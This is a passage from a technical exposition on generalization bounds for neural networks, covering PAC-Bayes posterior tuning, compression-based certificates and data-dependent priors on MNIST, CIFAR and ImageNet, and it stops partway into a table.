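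Hinton and van Camp trained a network with 521 weights on 105 examples to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. Without a penalty on the information in the weights, its squared error on test data was 0.967 times the error from always guessing the average. With the penalty, this ratio fell to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 they got from ordinary weight decay. They had to introduce the penalty gradually, because otherwise the weights settled into a configuration that ignored the inputs. By their measure, that configuration had the shortest total description, which they call a serious embarrassment. They did not compute a generalization bound. They also fitted their prior to the data without accounting for this in the description length, and a valid bound would have to account for it.

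*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) puts the same idea geometrically. It considers the largest box around a trained weight vector, with one side per weight, in which the training error stays tolerable. The negative logarithm of the box's volume is, up to a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights. *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a *flat minimum* as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm searched for such regions directly. In a noisy task where only one of two inputs mattered, it switched off all but one hidden unit and set that unit's weight from the irrelevant input to zero. Their method does not need a prior, but the PAC-Bayes theorem does, and in that theorem a region's width matters only relative to the prior's spread and the region's distance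 from the prior's center.

### The first bounds, for two hidden units

Langford and Caruana used the theorem to compute bounds for real networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001). After ordinary training, they increased the noise on one weight at a time until training accuracy fell by a fixed amount, 1% or 5%, which gave a variance for each weight. Adding all the noise at once lowered accuracy too much, so they shrank all the variances by a common factor until the total drop matched the original target. The resulting Gaussian was their posterior, and their prior was a Gaussian centered at zero.

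Each network had two hidden units. One network learned an artificial task from 100 examples with 25 inputs, only one of which carried information. The other learned from 200 examples of the ADULT data set, a standard benchmark. For part of the training, the best available bound for ordinary networks was above 100, which means an error rate of over 10,000%. The bounds for the stochastic networks were two to three orders of magnitude lower and nonvacuous. The noise also did less harm than expected, raising the true error on ADULT by only about half a percentage point. Langford and Caruana describe their method as shifting work from the theoretician to the experimenter, whose extra effort tightens the bound.

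This procedure does not work for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy explain that when a network has far more weights than it needs, changing any one of them has almost no effect on the training error, so testing weights one at a time does not reveal which matter more. Langford and Caruana had suggested that adjusting the weights during the search for variances might give a better bound, and Dziugaite and Roy adjust all the weights and variances at once.

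### Tuning a posterior for a large network

They first train the network in the ordinary way, drawing initial weights $w_0$ at random with a standard deviation of 0.04 and running SGD through the 55,000 MNIST images 20 times in batches of 100. By then the network makes almost no training errors. They then center a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and start a second round of optimization from there.

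Dziugaite and Roy center the prior on $w_0$, the random initial weights, which is legitimate because $w_0$ does not depend on the training data. This works much better than centering the prior at zero because of a symmetry in the network. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change what the network computes, so an enormous number of weight settings give the same function. A prior centered at zero gives all of these settings equal density, so a posterior concentrated around one of them has a larger KL divergence from the prior. With 600 hidden units, correctly accounting for the swaps could reduce the KL term by up to $\log 600!$, or about 3,240 nats, but they found no practical way to do it. Random initialization picks out one of the equivalent arrangements. If SGD mostly keeps to that arrangement, the trained weights are closer to $w_0$ than to zero.

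Next comes the tuning. Dziugaite and Roy adjust the means $w$, the variances $s$ and the prior variance $\lambda$ together to minimize

$$\breve R(w,s)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+2\log\big(b\log\frac c\lambda\big)+\log\frac{\pi^2n}{6\delta}}{2(n-1)}}.$$

This is an upper limit on the bound that is easier to minimize. An error count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly, and $\breve R$ is instead the average of a smooth loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss. The square root replaces the exact inversion of kl. The first term favors low error throughout the region, and the second favors a wide region close to $w_0$. Each optimization step draws one random perturbation of the weights, computes the gradient at the perturbed network, and uses it to update all three sets of quantities. The procedure takes 150,000 such steps and then 50,000 smaller ones.

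Adjusting $\lambda$ to the data breaks the rule that the prior must be fixed before seeing the data. Dziugaite and Roy get around this with a union bound, as Langford and Caruana did. They allow only the values $\lambda=c\,e^{-j/b}$ for $j=1,2,3,\dots$, with $b=100$ and $c=0.1$, and give the $j$th value a share $6/(\pi^2j^2)$ of the failure probability $\delta$. The shares add up to 1, so the theorem holds for all the allowed values at once. After the optimization, they round $\lambda$ to an allowed value. At the starting value of $\lambda$, the union bound adds about 12 nats, which is negligible beside a KL divergence in the thousands.

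The theorem also requires the average training error over all networks in the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly. Dziugaite and Roy draw 150,000 networks from the posterior, measure their training error, and use a tail bound for repeated coin flips to get an upper limit on the true average. With so many draws, this adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The tail bound may fail with probability 0.01 and the PAC-Bayes bound with probability 0.025, so the final certificate holds with probability at least 0.965.

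### The results, and one row worked through

The table gives the results for the six MNIST networks and for one trained on random labels. The error rates are for the stochastic networks.

| Hidden layers × units | Training error | Test error | KL divergence (nats) | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
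| 2 × 600 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135% (vacuous) |

In the first row, the KL divergence is 5,144 nats. The two logarithmic terms add about 27, and dividing by $n-1=54{,}999$ gives $c=0.094$. The training error is 0.028, so the limit on the risk is the value of $p$ that solves

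$$0.028\log\frac{0.028}{p}+0.972\log\frac{0.972}{1-p}=0.094,$$

which is $p=0.161$. The square-root form would have given $0.028+\sqrt{0.047}$, or 24.5%. Most of the 16.1% comes from the KL divergence: with no training errors at all, the limit would still be 9%. To certify a risk of 5% at the same training error, the KL divergence would have to fall to about 300 nats.

The 5,144 nats average out to 0.011 nats for each of the 471,000 weights, so the posterior adds hardly any information about a weight, on average, to what the prior contained. The posterior also passes Hinton and van Camp's test, because 5,144 nats is less than a seventh of the 38,000 nats that 55,000 binary labels can contain. The posterior for random labels fails the test, since it contains over five times as much information as the labels.

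The bound grows slowly with the size of the network. The largest two-layer network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its KL divergence is only one and a half times as large. But the bound does not rank the networks correctly by test error, since the three-layer network has the lowest test error and the second-highest bound. Dziugaite and Roy point out that larger networks have more symmetries, so their KL divergences may overstate their true complexity more.

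The 135% for random labels is the square-root penalty alone, and it is partly due to a failure of the optimization. A posterior equal to the prior would have a KL divergence of zero and a training error of about 50%, giving a bound just above 50%. That bound would correctly guarantee nothing better than guessing. As Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge, the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50% as the KL divergence fell, but it stopped at 11%.

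### Do flat minima explain generalization?

Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis is that SGD finds good solutions only where a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. Their results support it for these six networks. They had to let the means move away from the SGD weights to get bounds this tight, so the wide region might have been somewhere else. To check, they drew 10,000 networks from each posterior and compared their distances from its center with that of the SGD weights, dividing each weight's displacement by the standard deviation of its noise. For true labels, the SGD weights were closer to the center than every draw. In so many dimensions nearly all draws lie at about the same distance, so the typical weight moved by less than one standard deviation. With random labels, the weights moved considerably further.

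The theorem shows how flatness can help explain generalization. If a network lies in a wide region of low training error, not too far from a prior fixed in advance, it belongs to a family of networks whose average risk is low. Earlier arguments for flat minima had not quantified this connection. Dziugaite and Roy also cite experiments by Keskar and colleagues in which training with large batches tended to produce sharper minima and worse generalization.

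Flatness, however, can be enough for generalization without being necessary. A sharp minimum makes the bound large, but a large bound does not show that a network generalizes badly. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in flatness. The rescaling that made the norm-based measures misleading has this effect: if the weights into a hidden unit are 1,000 times larger and those out of it 1,000 times smaller, the outgoing weights tolerate 1,000 times less noise. The divergence that matters is between the distributions over functions. It is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights and may be far smaller, but nobody knows how to compute it for a large network.

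The experiment also does not show why SGD ends up in such regions. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether it must do so under natural conditions. They suspect that one of these conditions is almost noise-free labels, which MNIST nearly satisfies.

### What the bound costs

The 16.1% certificate applies to the stochastic network, which uses fresh noise for every prediction, and not to the network that SGD produced. The stochastic network had a test error of 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for the SGD network. The certificate also bounds the risk of a single network drawn once from the posterior and then kept fixed, but only on average over draws. For individual draws, it directly implies only that at most half have a risk above 32%. Removing the randomness takes further arguments, which have drawbacks of their own.

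The bounds are also about five to six times as large as the measured test errors. Part of this gap comes from the shape of the posterior. Because the noise on each weight is independent, the Gaussian cannot match a region where several weights can vary widely only if they vary together, so it has to shrink to fit inside. The objective may also contribute, though it is probably not the main cause. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, note that the square-root form is loose at small losses, where neural networks operate, and they obtained tighter certificates on MNIST with objectives that are better there. But Dziugaite and Roy had tried such an objective and found no difference, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also improved on the original results when they reused the original objective with their own training strategy. Much of the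 later progress came from learning the prior's center from part of the training data.

The computation is heavy for such small networks. Dziugaite and Roy did not use batches when tuning the posterior, so the 200,000 steps took 200,000 passes through the training set, compared with 20 for the original training. Estimating the error then required running another 150,000 networks. A held-out test bound needs one pass over the 10,000 test images, and it bounds the unmodified SGD network's error at about 2.3%.

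## Compression: bounding the error of a network with a short description

Posterior tuning keeps the KL divergence small by leaving the weights uncertain. A network with fixed weights can also have a useful error bound if its description is short, because a $b$-bit description gives the network a prior probability of $2^{-b}$, however many weights it has. Bounds of this kind were the first informative ones for networks trained on ImageNet.

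### From a code to a prior

A code assigns a string of bits to every network it can describe. If no string is the beginning of another, the values $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the length of each network's string, add up to at most 1, as a prior requires. If we feed coin tosses to the decoder until it outputs a network, each network with a $b$-bit string comes out with probability $2^{-b}$. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 because the decoder outputs only one network.

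An ordinary compressed file does not mark its end, so the description has to include the file's length. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) allows for any length up to $2^{72}$ bits, which adds 72 bits to the description. Lotfi and colleagues use a prior that adds only about $2\log_2 b$ bits for a file of $b$ bits.

For a posterior that always picks the same network, the KL divergence is then $b\log 2$ nats. If the network makes no errors on its $n$ training examples, the small-kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem becomes, apart from small logarithmic terms,

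$$R(h)\le 1-2^{-b/n}.$$

A description of one bit per training example therefore limits the error to 50%, and two bits per example limit it to 75%. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, a network that fits into 1 KB (8,192 bits) has an error of at most 9%, and one that needs 6 KB, at most 43%.

The code has to be fixed before training because otherwise any network could have a short description. Someone could train a network that memorizes its training data, then define a code in which the single bit 0 stands for that network, and wrongly conclude that it generalizes almost perfectly. A less obvious version of the same mistake is to include weights learned from the training data in the decoder. The decoder may contain the architecture, the random initial weights and any other random numbers drawn before training, because none of these depend on the data.

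Experimenters who try several codes and keep the best one can still get a valid bound if the description states which one they used. Stating a choice among $H$ options known in advance adds $\log_2 H$ bits to the description. Lotfi and colleagues considered up to four learning rates, 18 sizes of the space in which they trained, five codebook sizes and two ways of initializing the codebook. There are at most 720 combinations, so stating which one was used takes at most ten bits, which raises the error bound on MNIST by less than 0.02 percentage points.

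### Noise stability

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues looked for a property that would explain why trained networks have short descriptions. They injected random noise into single layers of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was a tenth as large as the layer's normal input, and it shrank rapidly as it passed through the higher layers. Trained layers transmit real signals much better than random noise. The bounds based on weight norms don't reflect this, because they are calculated as if every layer magnified an error as much as it could.

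Noise stability makes a crude approximation of the weights good enough. Before seeing the data, draw $k$ random matrices $M_1,\dots,M_k$ with entries $+1$ and $-1$. After training, replace a layer's weight matrix $A$ by

$$\hat A=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\langle A,M_i\rangle M_i,$$

where $\langle A,M_i\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Only these $k$ numbers depend on the training data. The random matrices are part of what Arora and colleagues call a helper string, which the decoder already has. The error in $\hat A$ acts much like Gaussian noise, so the later layers suppress most of it and $k$ can be small.

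Suppose that a compressed network with $q$ adjustable numbers, each taking one of $r$ values, reproduces the original network's scores on every training example to within $\gamma$. With high probability, its risk is then at most

$$\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the original network's margin-based training error, as in the norm-based bounds.

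For one of the later layers of VGG-19, with 2.4 million weights, this analysis gave about 23,000 effective parameters, or 1%. It did much worse on the early layers, where it gave 3.5 million effective parameters for 590,000 weights. The total is far larger than the number of training images, and these figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the bound is still vacuous. But it is many orders of magnitude smaller than the best norm-based bound, which is about $10^{15}$. Like the test error, the compression bound also kept improving after the training error had reached almost zero.

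### The first informative bounds for ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues ran existing compression software, developed to fit networks onto small devices, and measured the result instead of trying to prove that networks are compressible. The software prunes the network by setting most of its weights to zero, then rounds each remaining weight to one of a few values in a codebook. The compressed file lists the codebook, the positions of the nonzero weights and the codebook entry for each.

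In an experiment on MNIST, compression removed all but 1.5% of the 431,000 weights in LeNet-5, an early image classifier, and reduced the network to 8.1 KB. Adding some random noise to the remaining weights barely reduced accuracy. By the bits-back argument, this tolerance allows 1.9 KB to be subtracted from the size, provided that the bound applies to a stochastic network, whose weights include the noise. The effective size of 6.23 KB gave an upper bound of 46% on the error.

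For ImageNet they chose MobileNet, a network designed to be small, and pruned two thirds of its weights. The compressed file took up 452 KB, or 350 KB after the refund, and the stochastic network misclassified 35% of the training images. The bound follows from these two numbers. A size of 350 KB is 2.87 million bits, or 1.99 million nats. Dividing by the 1.28 million training images gives 1.55 nats per image, so the limit is the value of $p$ that solves

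$$0.35\log\frac{0.35}{p}+0.65\log\frac{0.65}{1-p}=1.55,$$

which is $p=0.965$. The square-root formula would have given 123%, so this bound is nonvacuous only because of the sharper inequality. (Zhou and colleagues used an inequality due to Catoni that gives practically the same value.) If the network may name five of the 1,000 classes and counts as right when one of them is correct, the limit is 89%. AlexNet and VGG-16, with 61 and 128 million weights, were still out of reach.

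Zhou and colleagues estimated that the bound would become sharp if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy had an effective size of 30 KB. The same calculation supports their estimate, since it would bound the error at about 32%, compared with a true error of 30%.

### Training in a random subspace

Pruning starts from a network trained without regard to its description length. Lotfi and colleagues instead train the network in a form that already has a short description, in four steps.

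They begin by restricting training to a random subspace. If the network has $D$ weights, they write them as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the random initial weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $w$ is a vector of only $d$ numbers. Training adjusts $w$ alone. Every weight can still move, but only in $d$ independent directions, chosen before seeing the data. The decoder can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a random seed, so the description needs to contain only $w$. The method builds on work by Li and colleagues, who used such subspaces to measure how hard a task is: the harder the task, the more dimensions a network needs to fit the data. Multiplying by a dense $P$ is slow for large networks, so Lotfi and colleagues build it from much smaller random matrices, which they found worked about as well.

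Next they quantize $w$, rounding each entry to the nearest of $L$ values. They learn these values together with $w$ in 30 more passes through the data. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent, so they compute the gradients for $w$ as if there were no rounding.

Then they compress the rounded entries by arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones. If a fraction $p_k$ of the entries take the $k$th value, the description has at most

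$$\Big\lceil -d\sum_k p_k\log_2p_k\Big\rceil+L\big(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil\big)+2$$

bits. The first term is for the entries themselves, and the second is for the codebook and the frequencies. The best MNIST bound used $d=1{,}000$ and $L=7$, for which the formula gives at most about 3,000 bits, close to the 0.38 KB that they report.

Finally, they choose the subspace dimension $d$. Increasing $d$ reduces training errors but lengthens the description, so they compute the bound for each dimension on their list and keep the lowest. Naming the chosen dimension adds a few bits to the description. The best dimension was 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

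The table shows their results with priors that do not depend on the training data, next to those they list for Zhou and colleagues' method. The last column gives the training error implied by the size and the bound, calculated with the small-kl formula.

| Data set | Bound, Zhou and colleagues | Bound, Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed size | Implied training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 0.38 KB | about 4% |
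| FashionMNIST | 91.6% | 32.8% | 0.8 KB | about 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 1.2 KB | about 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 4.1 KB | about 63% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 46.3 KB | about 73% |

These certificates cover a single network with fixed weights, unlike those of Dziugaite and Roy or of Zhou and colleagues. With a variable-length code, the bound can't be tightened to account for noise tolerance, because the codeword lengths depend on the weights and the divergence no longer splits into a sum that a computer can evaluate.

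The ImageNet row shows that a network can compress well and still have a weak error limit. The compressed network took up 46 KB, not far from the 30 KB that Zhou and colleagues had hoped for. With their assumed training error of 10%, the limit would have been about 38%. But by this calculation the compressed network misclassified nearly three quarters of its training images, and the limit can't be lower than the training error.

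### Shuffled pixels and random labels

Lotfi and colleagues argue that compressibility alone can explain many facts about generalization, and tested this by removing structure from the data. On CIFAR-10, they compared a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, with a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike. Each had about 500,000 weights. The convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. They then shuffled the pixels, which destroys local patterns. The fully connected network's bound did not get worse, but the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound was now the worse of the two.

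When they shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% at every subspace dimension. No code for the networks could have lowered it much, because a network that fits all the labels is, together with the images, a description of those labels, and almost no random sequence has a description much shorter than itself. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take up 20.3 KB, so a network that fits random labels needs at least about that much. At that size, the formula $1-2^{-b/n}$ gives 90%, which is exactly the error of guessing at random among ten classes. For the true labels, their best network and the corrections for its mistakes together took up only 8.6 KB.

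But some kinds of compressibility don't indicate learning. Zhou and colleagues pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. Every network, even the one trained only on random labels, could lose half its weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy. The networks trained with more random labels deteriorated faster only when more than half the weights were removed.

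Many researchers have suggested that the noise in SGD, which comes from computing each gradient from only a few examples, steers training toward solutions that generalize. When Lotfi and colleagues removed this noise by computing each gradient from the whole training set, their best MNIST bound was 11.2%, compared with 11.6% for SGD. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the bound was 75.3% without the noise and 74.7% with SGD. The noise may help, but networks can be compressible without it.

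### The objection that the bound explains the wrong network

Zhang and Louis accept that these bounds are tight but doubt that they explain generalization. They recomputed the bounds for training sets of different sizes. The quantized network's training error was large, and it grew with the size of the training set until it was close to the network's test error. The KL divergence, which is the bound's complexity term, barely changed on either MNIST or CIFAR-10, even when they raised the subspace dimension for CIFAR-10 from 3,500 to 10,000. They conclude that the bound mostly reflects the training error caused by compression, and that its complexity term does not reflect how difficult the data are. Ordinary networks reach almost zero training error, so Zhang and Louis think the bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than what makes the original network generalize.

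The training errors implied by the table support the first part of this criticism for the harder data sets. Training error makes up about 32 of the 58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 73 of the 93.5 on ImageNet. But on MNIST, the complexity penalty makes up more of the bound than the training error does.

The flat KL divergence is less damaging than it looks, and the bound still explains why the compressed network generalizes. Once the subspace dimension and codebook size are fixed, the description length can hardly change regardless of the data, so the experiment could not have turned out very differently. In Lotfi and colleagues' full procedure, the dimension varies with the task, and the compressed size rises from 0.38 KB for MNIST to 46.3 KB for ImageNet. A network that has learned a regularity should also have a constant description length, since memorizing more examples takes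 more bits. And if the length stays the same while the number of examples grows, the theorem implies that the quantized network's training and test errors converge, as Zhang and Louis observed.

A bound on the compressed network does not explain why the original network, which fits its training data almost perfectly, also has a low test error. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether the performance of a compressed network can limit that of the uncompressed one, and they do not claim that networks generalize only if they are compressible. Their method also gives better bounds for small networks. When they varied the width of the CIFAR-10 network, the version with the best bound had only slightly more weights than there were training images, although larger networks tend to generalize better in practice.

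Zhang and Louis show that a complexity term can track the difficulty of the data. Their preferred bound depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. For a fully connected network trained on 10,000 MNIST images, it bounds the test error at 14%, while the actual error is about 3%. Shuffling each image's pixels independently at random, which destroys the pattern, raises the bound to 53%. But the bound relies on an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide, and it applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, so it cannot reflect differences between optimizers or certify the network that training produced.

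Two papers from 2026 still use description length but measure it from the training process instead of the final weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a sender transmits the training labels in blocks, encoding each block with the predictions of a network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver can repeat the training and so also obtains the network. The measure is the total number of bits sent minus the number the final network would have needed to encode the same labels. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the gap between training and test error was 0.92, and the correlation was similarly strong across 99 networks on CIFAR-100. This is evidence that a description length can track the generalization of ordinary, uncompressed networks, but it does not provide a usable certificate. The paper's theorem multiplies the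 expected measure by $2/\delta$, which is 40 at 95% confidence, and covers only a fixed, finite test set. Yang and colleagues report no numerical error bound.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, agree that the length of a code for the weights doesn't reflect how much a network has learned, because it grows with the number of weights. Their alternative applies to generative models, which produce text or images. A student model proposes examples for its own training, and a teacher model picks among them so that the chosen examples follow the teacher's distribution. The description records only the picks. These take few bits when the student's distribution is already close to the teacher's, so the description grows mainly with what the student still has to learn. By this measure, larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss. On CIFAR-5M,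 a collection of small images, the resulting bounds improved with model size when the amount of data was fixed. The bounds therefore no longer favor small networks, at least for generative models, but they cover only the student.

### What the certificate costs

Arora and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees the performance of the compressed network, not the original. Extending the guarantee to the original would require showing that it is stable to noise on all inputs, not just the training examples. The other error bounds in this section have the same restriction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes the need for compression or quantization as a drawback of earlier bounds and avoids it. Bazinet and colleagues use certified surrogates to obtain bounds for unmodified networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

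Anyone who wants to use a compression bound as it stands must deploy the compressed network. Finding a good one takes a training run for each subspace dimension, and Lotfi and colleagues report about 8,000 GPU hours for all their experiments. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. Their certified CIFAR-10 network, limited to 3,500 adjustable numbers with seven possible values each, misclassified about a third of its own training images. The VGG-19 that Arora and colleagues trained normally classified all of its training images correctly and misclassified 7.6% of the validation images.

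## Data-dependent priors: spending training data to tighten the bound

The priors in the last two sections are centered on random weights and contain no information about the task, so the KL divergence counts everything the network learns. A prior trained on some handwritten digits would be much closer to the trained network. The PAC-Bayes theorem allows this because it requires the prior to be independent only of the examples used to evaluate the bound. With priors trained on part of the data, certificates fell from above 10% to about 1.5% on MNIST, and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet. It is less clear what these certificates add to an ordinary validation score.

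### Splitting the training set

We split the $n$ training examples into a prior set of $m$ and a certificate set of $n-m$, without looking at the data. We train a network on the prior set and center the prior $P$ on its weights. We then train the posterior $Q$ on all $n$ examples but evaluate the bound only on the certificate set. The small-kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem applies as before, with the certificate-set error replacing the training error and $n-m$ replacing $n$.

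This is valid because, once the prior set has been drawn, the prior is a fixed distribution and the certificate set is a fresh sample that had no influence on it. The theorem holds for every posterior at once, including one trained on both sets.

Using examples to train the prior leaves fewer for the bound, so the theorem divides the KL divergence by a smaller number. If half the examples go to the prior, each nat of KL divergence counts double. The split then tightens the bound only if it cuts the divergence by more than half, and in practice it cuts it by far more.

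Dziugaite and Roy tried in 2018 to avoid the split by using all the data for both purposes. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy trained the prior with a version of SGD that adds random noise at every step. Enough noise makes the result differentially private, which means changing any one example hardly changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Such a prior depends only weakly on the sample, and a correction term in the bound can account for the dependence. However, the privacy guarantee covered only the distribution that the noisy training approaches in the limit, not the result of a finite run. Lower test error also came with a looser bound. On MNIST, the lowest bound was 21%, for a stochastic network with a test error of 12%. When they concentrated the weights more tightly on low training error, the test error fell to 6% but the bound rose to 65%. Pérez-Ortiz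 and colleagues split the data instead and obtained a bound of 2.8% and a test error of 2.0% with the same architecture.

### The oracle prior

How good could a prior be if it used no training data but its designer knew the distribution $D$ exactly? Langford and Blum raised this question in 2003. Suppose a learning algorithm turns a sample $S$ into a posterior $Q(S)$. For any prior $P$,

$$\mathbb E_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(S)\|P)\big]=\mathbb E_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(S)\|P^*)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P),\qquad P^*=\mathbb E_S[Q(S)].$$

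Only the last term depends on $P$, and it is zero when $P=P^*$. The prior that minimizes the average divergence is therefore $P^*$, the posterior averaged over all the samples that might have been drawn. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) call it the *oracle prior* in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. It is a valid prior because it depends on the distribution and not on the sample, but computing it requires knowing the distribution. With this prior, the average divergence equals the mutual information $I(w;S)$ between the weights $w$ and the sample $S$, which measures how much information the weights contain about the particular examples.

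In 2007, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed learning priors from data and found that this made their bounds much tighter. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that this early work used the data to estimate the oracle prior. The bound included a penalty for errors in the estimate, so on average it could not be tighter than the bound the oracle prior would give.

Dziugaite and colleagues show that a prior trained on some of the actual examples can beat the oracle. They use a simpler form of the PAC-Bayes bound,

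$$R(Q)\le\frac{\hat R(Q)}{\beta}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac1\delta}{2\beta(1-\beta)\,n},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. For a prior that may depend on a prior set $S_J$ of $m$ examples, the best choice is $\mathbb E[Q(S)\,|\,S_J]$, the average posterior over all the ways the rest of the sample might have turned out. On average, it gives a tighter bound than the oracle exactly when

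$$\frac{I(w;S)}{n}-\frac{I(w;S\,|\,S_J)}{n-m}>2(1-\beta)B+\frac{m\log(1/\delta)}{n(n-m)}.$$

Here $B$ is the amount by which the error on the certificate set exceeds the error on the whole sample, and the last term is usually small. The left-hand side compares the information per example before and after the split. If the two rates are the same, the left-hand side is zero and the split doesn't tighten the bound. The split helps if the examples in the prior set shaped the weights more than the others did.

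### An example in which the prior has to see data

SGD can give some examples more influence than others because its steps usually shrink during training. Dziugaite and colleagues build this into the linear model that Nagarajan and Kolter used to argue against uniform convergence. As before, one part of each input reveals the label, the other part is noise in $D$ dimensions, and the algorithm goes through the data once. The step size $\eta_t$ for example $t$ is now proportional to $1/t$. At the end, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of variance $\kappa$ to each of the $D$ weights on the noise inputs, which makes the classifier stochastic.

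The weights on the informative part are the same for every sample, so the best prior predicts them exactly. The other weights accumulate noise from each input. If the noise in each input has variance $\sigma^2/D$ per dimension, the expected KL divergence under the best prior is

$$\frac D2\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{D\kappa}\sum_{t\notin J}\eta_t^2\Big),$$

where the sum covers only the examples that the prior has not seen.

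With 100 examples and 1,000 noise dimensions, the oracle prior gives an expected bound of at least 110%, which is vacuous, and no other data-free prior can do better on average. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the expected bound is at most about 15%. Those 24 examples account for 98% of the sum of the squared step sizes, so a prior that depends on them captures most of the accumulated noise. Leaving them out of the error estimate does little harm because the classifier also does well on the other 76.

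The example depends on the shrinking steps, and it concerns one kind of bound. To test whether real networks behave similarly, Dziugaite and colleagues compared SGD runs on a full training set with runs on only an initial portion of it, starting from the same weights and processing that portion in the same order. The more data the two runs shared, the closer their final weights were, so much of SGD's unpredictability arises early in training.

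They then centered the prior on the weights from the shorter run and the posterior on those from the full run. The best bound for MNIST was about 11%, compared with the 46% that Zhou and colleagues obtained by compression. In all three setups, the best prior used some data. The bound got looser the longer SGD had trained, probably because the later adjustments moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict. They also tried to approximate the ideal prior by giving the shorter run extra data from the same distribution. Once the prior set contained 40% of the training data, the extra data no longer brought the prior closer to the final weights.

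### Certificates close to the test error

The bounds improve further if the posterior is free to move away from the SGD weights. When Dziugaite and colleagues trained the posterior to minimize the bound, a fully connected network on MNIST had a bound of 30.3% with a data-free prior and 3.1% with a prior trained on 70% of the data. The test error fell from 11.6% to 2.2%. (An earlier preprint by Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári had reported a bound of 2.3% for this architecture with a data-free prior. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, and a later paper that shares two of the preprint's authors reports about 32%.)

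In that later paper, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained the best-known certificates of this kind. They train the center of the prior in the ordinary way on 50% or 70% of the data, using dropout, which switches off random units during training, to limit overfitting. They then start the posterior at the prior and train it on all the data to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound that uses a smooth loss in place of the error count. They compute the final certificates by Dziugaite and Roy's procedure, so these too apply to a stochastic network and hold with probability at least 0.965.

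| Network | Data for the prior | Certificate | Test error, stochastic network | Test error, center of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | none | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 50% | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |

Ordinary training on nearly all the data gave test errors of 0.9% on MNIST and 14.1% on CIFAR-10, so obtaining these certificates reduced accuracy only slightly. The CIFAR-10 network has about 13 million parameters. For the MNIST network with a trained prior, the KL divergence was less than ten nats, compared with more than 5,000 for Dziugaite and Roy's networks.

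Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, found a way to minimize the bound on the actual error rate without a substitute loss. The certificates fell slightly, to 1.44% on MNIST and 15.95% on CIFAR-10. The improvement was much larger with a data-free prior, where the MNIST certificate fell from 21.7% to 13.5%.

### How much data to give the prior

Using more data for the prior improves the network but leaves fewer examples for the certificate. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) varied the share of data used for the prior on six data sets. The table gives the certificates for five and omits the sixth because its published figures appear to contain a misprint.

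| Data set | Training examples | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
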